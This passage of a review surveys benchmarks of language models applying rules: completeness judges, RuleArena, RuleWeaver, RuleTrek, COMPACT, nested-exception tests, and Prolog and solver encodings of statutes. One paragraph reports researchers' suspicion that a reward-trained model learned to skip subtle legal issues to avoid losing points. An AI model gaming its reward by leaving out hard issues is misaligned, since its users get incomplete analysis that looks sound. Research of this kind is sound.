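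AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an evaluator separates responses with complete grounds from those with incomplete grounds. It is the probability that the evaluator gives a randomly chosen response with complete grounds a higher score than a randomly chosen one with incomplete grounds, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

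Among correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored highest of the 18 evaluators, at 57.26%, although it had done poorly on the cases themselves. Its lead over the next few evaluators is probably luck. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest judges in the group, scored 56%. It scored 71% when the test included wrong verdicts, since a response with a wrong verdict is incomplete by definition. With a pass mark set on separate data, it passed 96% of the correct responses with complete grounds but rejected only 9% of those with incomplete grounds.

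In one regulation case, eligibility required a soldier to have received treatment for a disability and to probably be discharged because of it. The only facts given were that the applicant's father had served in the army and lost a leg. The model wrote that the father was "likely discharged", which the facts don't establish. It then correctly found the evidence insufficient because nothing was known about treatment. Three judges put the probability that the model's grounds were complete at 90%, 98% and 90%.

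Labelling errors make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. If the experts were right wherever they disagreed with the automatic labels, and the labelling errors fell at random, a judge with a true AUROC of 61% would appear to score about 57%. The results by task are consistent with this. On contracts, where experts and automatic labels agreed 98% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 68%. On basketball, where agreement was 79%, all 15 LLM judges scored between 51% and 54%.

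Still, the weakness has turned up in different material. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of LLM judge on doctors' notes with one planted error each. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that reviewed lists of correct answers caught 71% to 86% of planted wrong entries but only 10% to 15% of planted omissions.

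Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to point to. A judge may also supply the missing step without noticing. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof in which a model skipped the rule connecting two facts to its conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. In a compliance case, the judge has the rule in its prompt and can easily read it into a response that never mentions it.

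Model judges do better with a list of what to look for. When Fox and colleagues had the judge first list the facts and then check the note for each one, it flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of those without. No ordinary design flagged flawed notes reliably more often than perfect ones. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) took its list from Korean court judgments, so the judge only had to decide whether a response covered each issue and resolved it as the court did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the GPT and Gemini judges agreed with lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, while two groups of lawyers agreed with each other at 0.87. The one judge examined in detail was usually too generous when it disagreed with the lawyers.

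### A scorer trained on complete grounds

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to score responses, using their labels for whether the grounds were complete. This scorer reached an AUROC of 69.24% among correct verdicts. A second scorer with the same base model and inputs, but trained on whether the verdict was correct, reached 58.87%. Against the experts' labels, the AUROCs were 67% and 53%, so the advantage doesn't come from imitating errors in the automatic labels.

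The trained scorer learned from responses to the same four tasks, though not from the test cases, so it could have learned what the checks require for each task. The existing evaluators had only written instructions. Nobody has shown that the trained scorer would work on a fifth kind of document. It is also unreliable. At its pass mark, it caught 34% of the correct verdicts with incomplete grounds, compared with 21% for the scorer trained on verdicts.

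Training on the wrong target could even make the grounds less complete. Lee and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that gave 50% of its points for the correct court order, 30% for resolving the issues correctly and 20% for mentioning them. The model got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues. They suspect that it learned to avoid subtle issues because it lost more points for reasoning wrongly about an issue than for leaving it out.

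A scorer can be used to select the best of several generated responses. With 16 responses to choose from, the scorer trained on complete grounds picked one with complete grounds 60.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a random choice. But the scorer trained only on verdicts did so 59.5% of the time, and the 1.2-point difference between the two scorers is within the margin of error.

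## Choosing and combining rules from a large set

A tax return or a basketball trade can depend on ten or more rules. A model has to pick these out of dozens and then combine what follows from each. It can fail in three ways, all of which can produce the same wrong verdict. Suppose that a company under the invented breach rule had encrypted its data, the intruder took the key, the theft affected 500 customers and the company reported after 73 hours. The company is non-compliant, but a model might call it compliant because of:

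- A missed rule: the model overlooks the words about the stolen key, so the encryption still seems to excuse the company.
- A misread rule: the model notices those words but takes them for a further excuse, although they restore the duty.
- A lost conclusion: the model correctly finds that the stolen key restores the duty. A few steps later it notes that the data was encrypted and decides that the company had nothing to report.

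If a model receives only the needed rules, applies each one correctly in isolation and still gets the case wrong, it failed to combine the results correctly.

### Baggage fees, tax returns and basketball trades

Zhou and colleagues released RuleArena in December 2024, so its original scores are out of date. Its 816 problems cover airline fees, income tax and the basketball cases that RGDT-Bench borrowed. The model has to add up the cost of tickets and checked bags, calculate a household's tax, or decide whether a set of trades and signings breaks the league's rules. The prompt contains all the rules for the subject (10 for the airline, 31 for tax and 54 for basketball), so the model doesn't have to search for them elsewhere.

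The strongest model in the original test was o1-preview. These are its scores without a worked example, in percent:

| Problems | Precision | Rules applied correctly | Recall | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, easiest | 100 | 97 | 89 | 54 |
| Airline, hardest | 100 | 96 | 86 | 21 |
| Tax, easiest | 100 | 99 | 100 | 72 |
| Tax, hardest | 100 | 91 | 98 | 19 |
| Basketball, easiest | 74 | not scored | 50 | 44 |
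| Basketball, hardest | 75 | not scored | 42 | 24 |

The first two scores count only the rules that the model used, so they can be high while the last is low. A model that applies the obvious rules and ignores the rest gets full marks on both. Omissions do lower recall, but only in proportion to their number. If a problem needs ten rules and the model misses one, its recall is 90% but its final answer is probably wrong. Small errors therefore add up, as in the example with six findings.

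Zhou and colleagues attribute the perfect precision on airline and tax problems to clear rules that are hard to confuse, but the scoring method may also have contributed. For these problems, GPT-4o read each answer and filled in a form that followed the reference calculation, which may have left no space for a rule outside that calculation. For basketball, GPT-4o went through a list of all the rules instead.

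The rules models missed most often were mainly those that apply only under certain conditions, such as the fee for an oversized bag. The rules they applied least accurately were mostly those that combine two or more earlier results. In one airline problem, a bag qualified for a $200 fee for being too heavy and a $30 fee for being too large. The airline charges only the higher fee, but the model added them and got $230. In a basketball problem, the model confused two exceptions to the salary cap and allowed a first-year salary of about $12.8 million, when the right exception allows about $8.0 million. That mistake would lead it to approve a $10 million contract that breaks the rules.

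Using more of the right rules didn't always make answers more accurate. With a worked example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B's recall of the right rules on the hardest basketball problems rose from 30% to 46%, but its accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. This set had only 46 problems, though accuracy on the harder basketball problems also fell for several other models.

### Newer scores and a mistake in the answer key

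Newer models do far better on the tax problems. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, tested three models, none of them its maker's strongest, on all 300 problems. GPT-6 Luna got 80% right, Claude Haiku 5.5 70% and Gemma 4 31B 65%, compared with about 40% for o1-preview.

Some of their remaining errors were correct answers marked wrong, because the program that computed the reference answers left out a boundary condition. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program did not apply this floor. In one case it carried −$1,090 forward and arrived at a refund of $387, when the household owed $703. Restoring the floor changed 27 reference answers and raised the three scores to 87%, 75% and 73%.

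The other two subjects also have flaws. Xiao and Cai found that the program that measures recall in basketball can't recognize some relevant rules, so it always counts them as missed. The airline's rules don't always settle which bag travels free. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used a logic program to list every answer the rules allow and found more than one for 94 of the 300 airline problems.

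Nair and colleagues also had four older open models answer directly. The models' replies to the tax problems averaged under 30 tokens, and none of the models got more than 10% of these problems right. The models differ from those of Xiao and Cai, but the result suggests that models still do badly on long calculations when they don't write out the intermediate results.

Performance on basketball problems seems to have improved less than on tax problems. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), when a search system chose about 21 of 195 rules for DeepSeek-V4, the model got 44% of 156 basketball problems entirely right, including the offending transaction and the responsible team. It did worse with all 195 rules in the prompt.

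### Making simple rules complex

RuleArena uses rules as airlines and tax authorities wrote them, which makes it hard to isolate what is difficult about a rule. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, built their rules step by step. They started with 200 simple rules of the form "if A, then B", which a language model had extracted from contracts, government reports, how-to guides and book summaries. Another model then changed each rule five times, using six types of change:

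| Type | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | a more general term | a rule on intellectual property infringement also covers a wider class of legal claims |
| Additive | a further condition or duty | an exporter needs a licence only if the government has not already approved the goods |
| Negate | a reversed condition, outcome or both | a rule on scores above 28.5 becomes a rule on scores that are not above 28.5 |
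| Exception | a special case where the rule doesn't apply | assigning a contract requires consent, except when assigning it to an affiliate |
| Conflict | a competing rule that takes priority | failing to correct a program is no breach, but it is one if the cause was fraud |
| Ironclad | a duty that nothing can override | an agency that sells property has a duty that no waiver can remove |

The first four changes to each rule were always of the first three types. Exceptions, conflicts and ironclad duties came only in the fifth round. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

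DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote 96 scenarios, each requiring five of the rules. It planned which rule's result would feed into which other, wrote a passage for each step, and merged the passages into a story of about 750 words with one question at the end. It also wrote the reference answers and marking schemes, so if it misunderstood one of its own rules, a correct answer would lose points. Language models reviewed the drafts and people inspected the accepted scenarios, which should have caught some of these mistakes.

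### Five rules out of 200

Each tested model was given a scenario and all 200 rules, and had to cite the rules it used. Recall is the share of the five needed rules that the model cited, while precision here means the share of cited rules that it applied correctly. The rubric score is out of 100 and covers nine aspects of the answer, each of which earns either all of its points or none. The five rules came from the same kind of source, such as contracts, in half of the scenarios and from different kinds in the other half.

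| Model | Same source: recall | Precision | Rubric | Mixed sources: recall | Precision | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.17 | 74.58 | 53.83 | 52.08 | 69.48 | 46.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.67 | 71.31 | 48.21 | 48.33 | 78.64 | 42.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.42 | 70.41 | 48.06 | 62.50 | 73.74 | 50.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.67 | 63.15 | 43.96 | 59.58 | 54.74 | 36.56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.92 | 55.13 | 32.50 | 59.17 | 56.53 | 28.48 |
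| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.00 | 47.43 | 29.69 | 52.08 | 43.06 | 21.15 |
| Mean of all 11 models | 64.81 | 62.89 | 38.70 | 52.88 | 65.31 | 34.65 |

On same-source scenarios, GPT-5.5 had the best rubric score and precision, while Kimi K2.6 had the best recall. The top of the ranking is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's rubric lead over Claude Opus 4.6 runs from −5 to 16 points.

Average recall fell by 11.9 points and the rubric score by 4.1 when sources were mixed, while precision rose slightly. The models cited fewer of the needed rules but applied the ones they cited about as well. A mixed scenario may combine a supply contract with advice on fish tanks, which makes it harder to guess which rules matter. But the two halves contain different scenarios, so one half may be harder for other reasons.

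Selecting the relevant rules accounts for only part of the difficulty. MiniMax-M2.7's average rubric score was 25.4 when it had to choose from 200 rules and 40.5 when it received only the five it needed. The smaller set raised its score by about 15 points but still left it nearly 60 points below full marks. With the five rules, it also cited only 85% of them, although all were relevant.

The models lost much of the rest when combining the rules. On average, they earned 14% of the points for following the chain of dependencies and 21% of those for intermediate conclusions. These items compare the answer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chain of reasoning, so they may penalize a valid shortcut, much as RGDT-Bench does. Scores were also lower in scenarios with longer chains, averaging 68 when the longest chain had two steps, 40 with three and 31 with four.

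Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so these scores probably understate what the same models can do. However, *DeonticBench* (2026), which has over 6,000 problems on taxes, baggage, immigration and housing, reports that extra reasoning effort doesn't consistently help.

### An exception read backwards

Yu and colleagues also scored each type of change by how often a model both cited the rule containing it and applied that rule correctly. GPT-5.4's scores, in percent, were:

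| Conflict | Ironclad | Abstract | Additive | Negate | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.44 | 46.97 | 44.11 | 41.93 | 40.85 | 36.59 |

Exceptions were also the hardest type on average across the 11 models, at 34.6%. The evidence for any single model is weaker. GPT-5.4 handled 30 of 82 exceptions and 44 of 89 conflicts correctly, a gap of 13 points with a standard error of about 7.5. Six models scored lowest on exceptions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on them than on any other type. A low score doesn't mean that a model misread the exception, because it may never have cited the rule.

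In one scenario, a model clearly did misread an exception. Under the rule, unpaid fees accrue interest unless the parties have an effective written forbearance agreement, in which a creditor agrees to hold off for a while. All that exists is an email promising to send a draft later. The correct reasoning is:

1. A promise of a future draft is not an effective agreement.
2. The exception therefore doesn't apply.
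3. The fees accrue interest.

The model correctly identified that there was no written agreement, but it applied the rule as if interest accrued only with one, so it concluded that no interest accrued. If it had applied the exception correctly but mistaken the email for an agreement, it would have reached the same wrong answer through a factual error.

Two other cases show the remaining errors. In one, a model missed the rule that turns several findings about a plan into definite duties to pay premiums and provide funding, so it described those duties as still pending. In the other, a model correctly found that a corrected disclosure blocked any further notification, but it did not use that finding when deciding two later questions about documenting an invention and amending an agreement.

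Such errors often occur together. Across all models, 72% of answers missed at least one needed rule, and 87% had a fault in breaking down the problem or linking its steps. Of the roughly 290 answers that cited all five needed rules, 75% still broke down the problem or linked its steps incorrectly. In the same group, 66% misapplied at least one rule, compared with 55% of all answers, perhaps because a model that cites more rules has more chances to get one wrong.

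### Mapping how clauses interact

The clauses of a contract are also connected. A clause that defines "Confidential Information" affects every clause that uses the term, and a clause permitting disclosure to a court limits the duty of secrecy. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *COMPACT*, recorded such connections in graphs that link clauses with arrows. GPT-4o first noted whom each clause binds, what it requires, permits or forbids, and by when. It then linked the clauses with six types of arrow: one clause can define a term in another, complement it, make an exception to it, depend on it, conflict with it or come before it in a sequence. A human reviewer judged 91% of the links correct in a sample of ten contracts.

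Singh and colleagues used graphs of 633 contracts to pick groups of clauses that interact in complicated ways, such as chains of definitions or several overlapping exceptions. GPT-4o wrote cases about these groups to form ACE, a benchmark of 4,700 scenarios. The compliant cases contain something that looks suspicious, and the violations include a plausible excuse. In the remaining third of the scenarios, the supplied clauses don't apply because the case was written for other clauses of the same contract. A legal expert agreed with the label on 46 of 50 sampled scenarios.

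The graph was useful for building the test, but nobody has shown that it helps a model judge a contract. The tested models received the text of the relevant clauses without the graph. Singh and colleagues also didn't compare these scenarios with ones that depend on a single clause, so the scores don't measure how much difficulty the interactions add.

They report 34% to 57% accuracy before fine-tuning and call this a challenge for state-of-the-art models, but the five models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters. Always answering "non-compliant" would score 36%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5%, exactly the score for always answering "compliant", and its other reported score suggests that it nearly always did.

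After fine-tuning on ACE, all five models scored between 74% and 79%. The improvement only partly carried over to other material, evidently because the models learned something about ACE's scenarios that is less useful elsewhere. On questions about the EU's AI Act, the best model rose from 74% to 77%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 60%.

In one of the AI Act cases, a system served only military purposes, which the Act excludes from its scope. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B's response included the conclusion that the Act did not apply to the system's use, but the final answer lost this conclusion and classified the system as prohibited because of data protection laws that were not in the prompt. The reference answer is "compliant", although "not applicable" would fit the instructions better.

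### What supplying the right rules changes

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a graph of the rules. It tested 11 models on 240 cases in six fields, with the facts of each case spread over several files. GPT-6 Astra drafted the cases, and 56 of them failed the first human review and needed revision.

Each model worked on the same cases in three ways. It identified the needed rules and their connections in the original documents, solved the case with a checked graph of those rules, and solved it from the original documents without the graph. A solution earns points only if the final answer is correct, and it loses some for faulty reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall:

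| Field | Rules per case | Identifying the rules | Solving, rules supplied | Solving, rules not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 65 | 86 | 86 |
| Games | 5.6 | 68 | 69 | 72 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 65 | 57 | 48 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 58 | 43 | 27 |
| PostgreSQL (a database system) | 13.9 | 47 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 9.1 | 62 | 60 | 55 |

The last two columns are comparable, and they show that supplying the rules made a large difference in procurement but none in tax or PostgreSQL. The first score uses a different scale, so the 62 and the 60 aren't evidence that finding and applying rules are equally hard.

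Across all models, the average score fell from 76.5 on cases with at most three rules to 23.6 on cases with 14 or more. But the number of rules doesn't fully explain the scores, since tax cases need more rules than cases in four other fields and still have the highest scores. Models may know tax law better from training, or its steps may be easier to follow.

In a game case, Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule that a protective ward disappears after it first triggers, but still treated the ward as active. The mistake affected every later event and led to a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the ward and solved the case.

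Yuan and colleagues sorted GPT-6.1 Sol's failures by the first decisive mistake. In 54.9% of them, the model had the evidence but chose the wrong rules. But supplying the rules raised its score only from 55.3 to 60.4, which closed about 11% of the gap to a perfect score. The other models gained between 3 and 10 points. Removing one kind of error often leaves the answer wrong, as Wei and colleagues found with missing evidence.

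## Nested exceptions and rules run as code

RuleWeaver and RuleTrek test whether a model can both pick the right rules out of many and handle the exceptions in them. *Confidently Wrong*, by Simpson, Kozak and Doake (July 2026), removes the need to pick rules. Each model received one short body of rules and a list of facts in fixed fields, such as age and flight hours, and only had to decide whether a person or claim qualified. The strongest models rarely made mistakes until the exceptions had exceptions of their own.

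### From "unless" to a formula

The clearest failures came from an invented statute, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Its rule on flight readiness has four parts:

- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- People with at least 1,000 flight hours are exempt whatever their age or mission.

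Call the four conditions A (500 hours and a licence), B (aged 60 or over), C (an orbital mission) and D (1,000 hours). The formula then takes three steps:

1. Age exempts someone only if the mission is not orbital, so the age exemption holds if B and not C.
2. Long experience exempts someone regardless, so a person is exempt if (B and not C) or D.
3. Only people who are not exempt have to satisfy A. A person therefore passes if

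A or (B and not C) or D.

A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 flight hours and no licence is eligible because D is true. A is false because the person has no licence, and B is false because 59 is below 60, whether or not the mission is orbital, but D is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called this person ineligible in all three runs.

The table shows how many of three runs each model got right in March 2026. All five applicants are eligible, since they also met the Act's other requirements.

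| Applicant | Eligible through | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | D | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | D | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A dolphin, 1,200 hours, orbital | D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Age 60, 999 hours, with a licence, orbital | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(The Act excludes only one species, and it isn't dolphins.)

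Simpson and colleagues think that most models treat the experience exemption as if it depended on age. This would explain only some of the errors. The 60-year-old in the last row, for example, has 999 hours, so the experience exemption is irrelevant. The orbital mission cancels the age exemption, but this person has a licence and more than 500 hours, so never needed one. Opus 4.6 seems to have treated the loss of an exemption as a ban. Sonnet 4.6 refused the 25-year-old but accepted the 22-year-old, although both qualify through D.

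### Scores by depth

The other cases come from two real UK immigration requirements and an invented insurance policy. These are the scores from March 2026, in percent:

| Rules | Cases | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK, one level | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| English language, two levels | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Spacecraft crew, three levels | 68 | 90 | 91 | 100 | 75 |
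| Construction insurance, five levels | 58 | not tested | not tested | 97 | not tested |

All the errors in this table were wrong refusals. Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. When Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, the model failed all 70 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was below 4.2% with 95% confidence, because 0.958⁷⁰ is about 0.05. A majority vote over several runs would therefore not have helped.

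The paper attributes the drop to depth. It cites a 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that language models get worse as a task combines more steps, even when they can do each step alone. The scores fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the four sets of rules differ in more than depth. The immigration rules are real law, which the models may have seen in training, while the spacecraft Act is invented. Simpson and colleagues also wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed.

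The one-level cases are also too easy to serve as a baseline. An applicant qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions: passing a test, being under 18 or at least 65, having a medical exemption, or receiving official discretion. The 56 cases combine seven ages with every yes/no combination of the other three conditions, and only three applicants do not qualify. A program that always answered "eligible" would score 95%. A better test of nesting depth would remove exceptions from the spacecraft rule one at a time and keep the applicants the same.

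### A prompt aimed at the fault

Simpson and colleagues then tried a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. The model wrongly refused 4 applicants, down from 7, but wrongly approved 20, up from none, so its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. GPT-5.4 made one mistake with the new prompt and none with the ordinary one.

The prompt's wording may partly explain the wrong approvals. The exemptions in this rule are not independent, since the age exemption depends on the mission. A model that followed the instruction literally could grant the age exemption to a 60-year-old applicant without checking the mission. Some of the wrong approvals were of this kind. But the model also approved applicants with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate, so the prompt seems to have made it more likely to approve applicants in general.

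This was only one prompt. Simpson and colleagues planned to test three others: one with worked examples, one in which the model criticizes its own answer, and one in which it decides each route separately before combining them. They had not run that comparison by July 2026.

### The same test in April

Most of the failures soon disappeared. Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April 2026 with the same prompt and the same model names:

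| Model and rules | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, spacecraft | not tested | 68 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, insurance | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 new cases. Sonnet 4.6's two extra errors could easily be chance. Opus 4.6's improvement could not, because a model with less than a 5% chance of success per attempt would not get most of the seven cases right by luck a few weeks later.

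Simpson and colleagues conclude that the providers changed the models without announcing it. The tests may instead have run differently, a problem their paper has had before. An early version gave GPT-5.3 a score of 27% on 11 insurance cases, but the test program had cut off some of the model's replies, and the corrected score was 64%. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of these cases right at a low reasoning setting. When they repeated that run with full logging, the model got all 11 right, and they had no saved script that reproduced the original score.

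Whatever the cause, an error rate measured for Opus 4.6 in March would have been wrong by April. This is now the paper's main argument for taking the model out of the final decision. The March figure would have been too high, but a silent change could also make a model worse.

To see whether the strongest models could still fail, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance cases. The policy, for a construction project, excludes the cost of repairing a defective part but covers damage to other property when that part fails. It doesn't cover property that workers damage just to reach the defect, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. That exception doesn't apply to design defects, unless the project is worth at least £500 million. In March, GPT-5.4 had got a case at exactly £500 million wrong and the same case at £800 million right, so that error had at least as much to do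 with the threshold as with how deeply the exceptions were nested.

Opus 4.7 got 18 of the 20 new cases right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 19. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting, where it answered without reasoning first, and 20 at the low reasoning setting. The three imperfect runs all made the mistake of approving a claim in which workers on a £200 million project had damaged property to reach a defective part. The damage was not a consequence of the part failing, and according to the answer key, such a claim fails before the exception for large projects comes into play.

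A single case can't show much, and this one's answer is open to question. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked them. The policy is invented, so no court has interpreted it. When three out of four runs agree on the verdict opposite to the one in the answer key, the key may be wrong or the policy unclear.

### Whether depth is a lasting limit

The April results show that at least some current language models can evaluate a three-level rule, as GPT-5.4 already could in March. Theory doesn't suggest a barrier at that depth. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that self-attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, can in principle handle nesting up to a fixed depth, though errors may increase as the nesting gets deeper. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), small models trained on nested brackets mastered shallow nesting but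 did poorly on deep nesting. Three levels of exceptions are shallow compared with such tests.

Better evidence supports the weaker claim that each added level of nesting makes errors more likely. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,790 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies, and on official English translations of 500 of them. The models had to mark the phrases in a provision that state a duty, a condition or an exception, and link each exception to what it limits. A provision without exceptions has depth 0, one with a direct exception has depth 1, and one with an exception to an exception has depth 2.

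| Model | Score for links, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues report that nested provisions are still harder among texts of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the drop. But other scores did not fall with depth. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were more than twice as likely to get the outline of the exceptions exactly right at depth 2 or more as at depth 0. The models detected that an exception had its own exception, but attached it to the wrong words.

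Chen and colleagues conclude that finding a rule is easier than understanding its scope, which is close to the claim that judging is harder than finding. Their overall scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The best model scored 0.45 for marking the right phrases and only 0.25 for linking them, but a link can be right only if both of its phrases are. If a model marks each phrase correctly 45% of the time, only about 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20% of its links will be right, even if it always links correct phrases properly. Errors in finding the phrases could therefore account for the whole difference. The task is also hard for people, since legally trained annotators working separately on complex passages produced exactly the same links only 66% of the time.

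Models can also make mistakes when exceptions aren't deeply nested. In Yu and colleagues' scenarios, which combine several rules, one model read a single exception backwards, and another applied the rules one by one but didn't carry a conclusion over to the rules that depended on it. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the spacecraft test on models newer than Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether today's models ever fail it. The results so far suggest that any fixed limit on how many exceptions models can handle is temporary, but that deeper nesting and rules that depend on each other still reduce accuracy somewhat.

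### The British Nationality Act as a program

A model that rereads a rule for each case can misread it each time. The alternative is to translate the rule into a formula once and have an ordinary program apply it. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 1981 Act's 73 pages into about 500 Prolog rules in two months, without expert legal help. Prolog is a programming language in which each statement has the form "conclusion if conditions".

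Section 11 of the Act contains an exception to an exception. People who met certain conditions became British citizens when the Act came into force. A person to whom some further description P applied did not, unless Q was true. The program expresses this in two rules:

- The Act prevents a person from becoming a citizen if P and not Q.
- A person becomes a citizen if the general conditions hold and the Act does not prevent it.

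Writing A for the general conditions, the result is

A and not (P and not Q), which is the same as A and (not P or Q).

An exception in the spacecraft rule excuses people from a requirement, so it adds another way to qualify, whereas an exception here takes citizenship away, so it adds a condition. Someone who learned only that "unless" means "or" would misread the second kind.

The word "not" needs care as well. In Prolog, "not P" is true if the program cannot show P, a convention called negation as failure. This usually suits exceptions, since it is natural to assume that a person is not excepted if nothing shows that they are. But it amounts to treating everything unknown as false, which gives the wrong answer about abandoned babies. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". With a naive translation, the program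 would reason as follows:

1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so it cannot show that either parent qualifies.
2. It therefore concludes that neither parent qualifies.
3. This counts as showing the contrary, so the baby does not become a citizen under this section.

The Act is meant to have the opposite effect. Sergot and colleagues solved this by requiring positive information that the father and the mother each fail to qualify. If either parent is unknown, that information is missing and the baby is a citizen.

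If someone later identifies the parents and neither of them qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove them. Defeasible logic handles rules that hold until an exception defeats them, and most boundary conditions that start with "unless" or "except" work this way. A 60-year-old crew member is presumed exempt until someone learns that the mission is orbital. If all the facts are known from the start, an ordinary formula such as A or (B and not C) or D is enough, because no conclusion has to be withdrawn.

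Sergot and colleagues tested their translation on only a limited number of cases, and later sections of the Act repeatedly forced them to rewrite earlier rules. For example, the Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child can become legitimate when its parents marry, so the program had to record who was a parent on a given date. They wrote that there is no rigorous way to justify such rules, only trial and error. They also left vague terms to the user, so the program would answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that this avoids having to put the vague concept into the program.

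### What execution guarantees

Simpson and colleagues propose a modern version of this approach. A language model reads the law and writes rules in a restricted language, citing the source of each one. A program converts the rules into formal constraints, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then checks them against the facts of each case. This type of solver can work out whether formulas about numbers and true/false values hold. The check takes less than a millisecond per case and doesn't use a language model.

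A correct verdict depends on four steps, and the solver guarantees only the last:

1. Someone has to find all the relevant text. If the search misses an exception, the formula will lack it too.
2. A model or a person has to translate the text correctly.
3. Someone has to establish the facts, such as how many flight hours a person has.
4. The program has to apply the formula to the facts.

A solver always applies the rule that 1,000 hours override everything else, and it always counts 500 hours as meeting a threshold of "at least 500". But if the translator wrote "more than 500", the solver will apply that mistake just as reliably. The program that generated RuleArena's reference tax answers left out one such detail and got 27 of them wrong, even though it ran without errors.

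In *Confidently Wrong*, the engine scored 225 out of 225. This was almost guaranteed, because its rules also defined the benchmark's correct answers. People had prepared the rules in advance and the facts came in fixed fields, so the engine skipped the first three steps, while the language models had to interpret the text. The comparison therefore shows that some models misread the rules, but it doesn't show that a system that also has to translate them would do better. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the engine and is testing it in UK immigration work, where solicitors make the final decisions.

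Chen and colleagues' results suggest that translating rules into code is a serious obstacle. They had a strong language model draft the links between exceptions and rules, and legally trained annotators checked the drafts. Only 40% of the drafts needed no structural changes, falling to 25% for provisions with nested exceptions. Using code moves the difficulty from applying exceptions to writing them down, but a translator has to get each rule right only once, and an expert can check the translation before anyone relies on it.

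The same rule can also produce different programs depending on the language it is written in. Chen and colleagues gave models official Chinese and English versions of 500 provisions and measured how often the resulting structures matched. The scores were between 0.30 and 0.38, where 1 is complete agreement. Some translations made it less clear which clause an exception limits, and some changed the order of a list.

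Providing a structure doesn't always help a model that makes the decision itself. When Chen and colleagues added one to the prompt for LegalBench questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 37.8% to 42.0%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 45.7% to 41.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, about six points, on cases where an exception applied.

### Nine tasks from LegalBench

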